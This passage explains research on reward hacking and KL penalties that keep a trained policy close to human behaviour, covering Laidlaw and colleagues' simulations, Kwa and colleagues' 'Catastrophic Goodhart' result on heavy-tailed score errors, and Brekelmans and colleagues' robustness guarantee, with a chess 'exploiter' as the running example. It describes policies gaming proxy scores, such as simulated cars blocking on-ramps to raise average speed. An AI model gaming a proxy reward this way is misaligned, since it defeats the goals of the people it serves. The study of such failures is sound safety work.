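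Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in several simulations. In the traffic test, a few automated cars drove among simulated human drivers, and the reference policy was a standard model of human driving. The proxy was average speed, and the real goal was short journeys for everybody. Without a penalty, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The table shows scores on the real goal, where higher is better. Each score is the median of five runs at the best penalty weight.

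| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Insulin | Simple grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ², states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

Comparing visited states made a large difference for insulin, where penalizing actions gave no improvement over the reference policy. In traffic, the case closest to the driving exploiters, an ordinary KL penalty on actions already achieved most of the improvement. The researchers chose the best penalty weight using the real goal, which a designer normally can't measure. However, comparing visited states worked over a wider range of weights, so a poor choice would probably matter less.

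The state-based penalty is harder to compute, because nobody can list how often each policy visits every possible position. Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator to estimate how much the policies differ in these frequencies, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. An exploiter's real goal is also unusually hard to specify, because whether an error is manufactured depends on how often it happens elsewhere.

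### When the score is wrong

Keeping an exploiter close to human play limits how often it does things humans rarely do, but those rare actions can still raise its average score a lot if the score is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), studies scores with heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as the errors get larger. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

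Suppose that under human play, the chance of a score above t is 1/t² for large t. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million games. An exploiter that raises their frequency to one in a thousand adds at least 1 point to its average score and diverges from human play by about 0.006 nats. If it instead raises the frequency of scores above 1,000,000 from one in a trillion games to one in a million, it gains at least as much while diverging by about 0.00001 nats. By choosing ever rarer errors, it can achieve an arbitrarily large gain with arbitrarily little divergence.

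Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible for any heavy-tailed score, and that the resulting policy can be no better on the real goal than the reference policy. It needn't be much worse either, since it behaves normally in nearly every game. The club player would face an almost ordinary opponent with the score of an excellent exploiter. Penalizing visited states instead of actions doesn't solve the problem if the penalty still uses KL divergence.

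Results are much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of the real goal. If the real goal also has no upper limit, the designer can get the best penalized policy to achieve as much of it as they want by lowering the penalty weight. Kwa and colleagues tested two programs that score language models' replies and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring text 1 percent of the time would have diverged by 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

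However, they don't consider independence realistic. Other researchers have found that training too hard against such scores makes replies worse, which shouldn't happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent. An exploiter's errors probably aren't independent either, because a stand-in for the club player is least reliable in the unusual positions where the exploiter has the most to gain.

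A bounded score prevents the heavy-tailed failure. In chess, the result of the game is bounded because nothing is worth more than the 1 point for a win. Using an engine's evaluation as the reward is riskier, because some engines give a forced checkmate an enormous number, and a false mate in the stand-in's games could then outweigh everything else. Limiting the evaluation to a range removes this risk. In other fields, a limit can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues mention stock trading, where huge gains and losses are real and an agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to consider them.

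A more favorable result comes from Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. They show that a KL penalty prepares a policy for certain errors in its reward, as if an opponent could lower the rewards after the policy was fixed. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the designer overstated the value of action a. The guarantee covers every set of errors for which:

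Σ τ(a) · exp( Δ(a)/λ ) ≤ 1

For all of these, the policy's true average value is at least as high as its original penalized objective, which is its predicted value minus the penalty. With a larger λ, the guarantee covers larger errors, but the guaranteed value is lower.

The sum is exactly 1 when there are no errors, so if the designer overstated some values, the guarantee applies only if the designer also understated others. In the example with the trade and the bait at λ = 0.1, the penalized objective is 0.087 points. The trade and the bait could each be worth 0.087 instead of 0.15, as long as the quiet move was worth 0.087 instead of 0.

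The guarantee doesn't cover the change that matters for manipulation. If the bait's value drops to 0.015 points and nothing else changes, the sum is 1.57 and the exploiter's true average is 0.062, below the promised 0.087. Subtracting λ times the logarithm of the sum from 0.087 gives a weaker guarantee of 0.042 points. Copying human play would score 0.033, so the penalized exploiter is certain to do better by the corrected measure, although it still plays the bait too often.

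The same sum connects this result with the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe. When overstatements are heavy-tailed under human play, the sum is infinite at every λ, and even the weaker guarantee disappears. The sum is always finite when overstatements are bounded, so a designer who can bound the error in each exploit value can calculate the worst average result before training the exploiter. The calculation accounts for manipulation only if the designer includes it in those errors.
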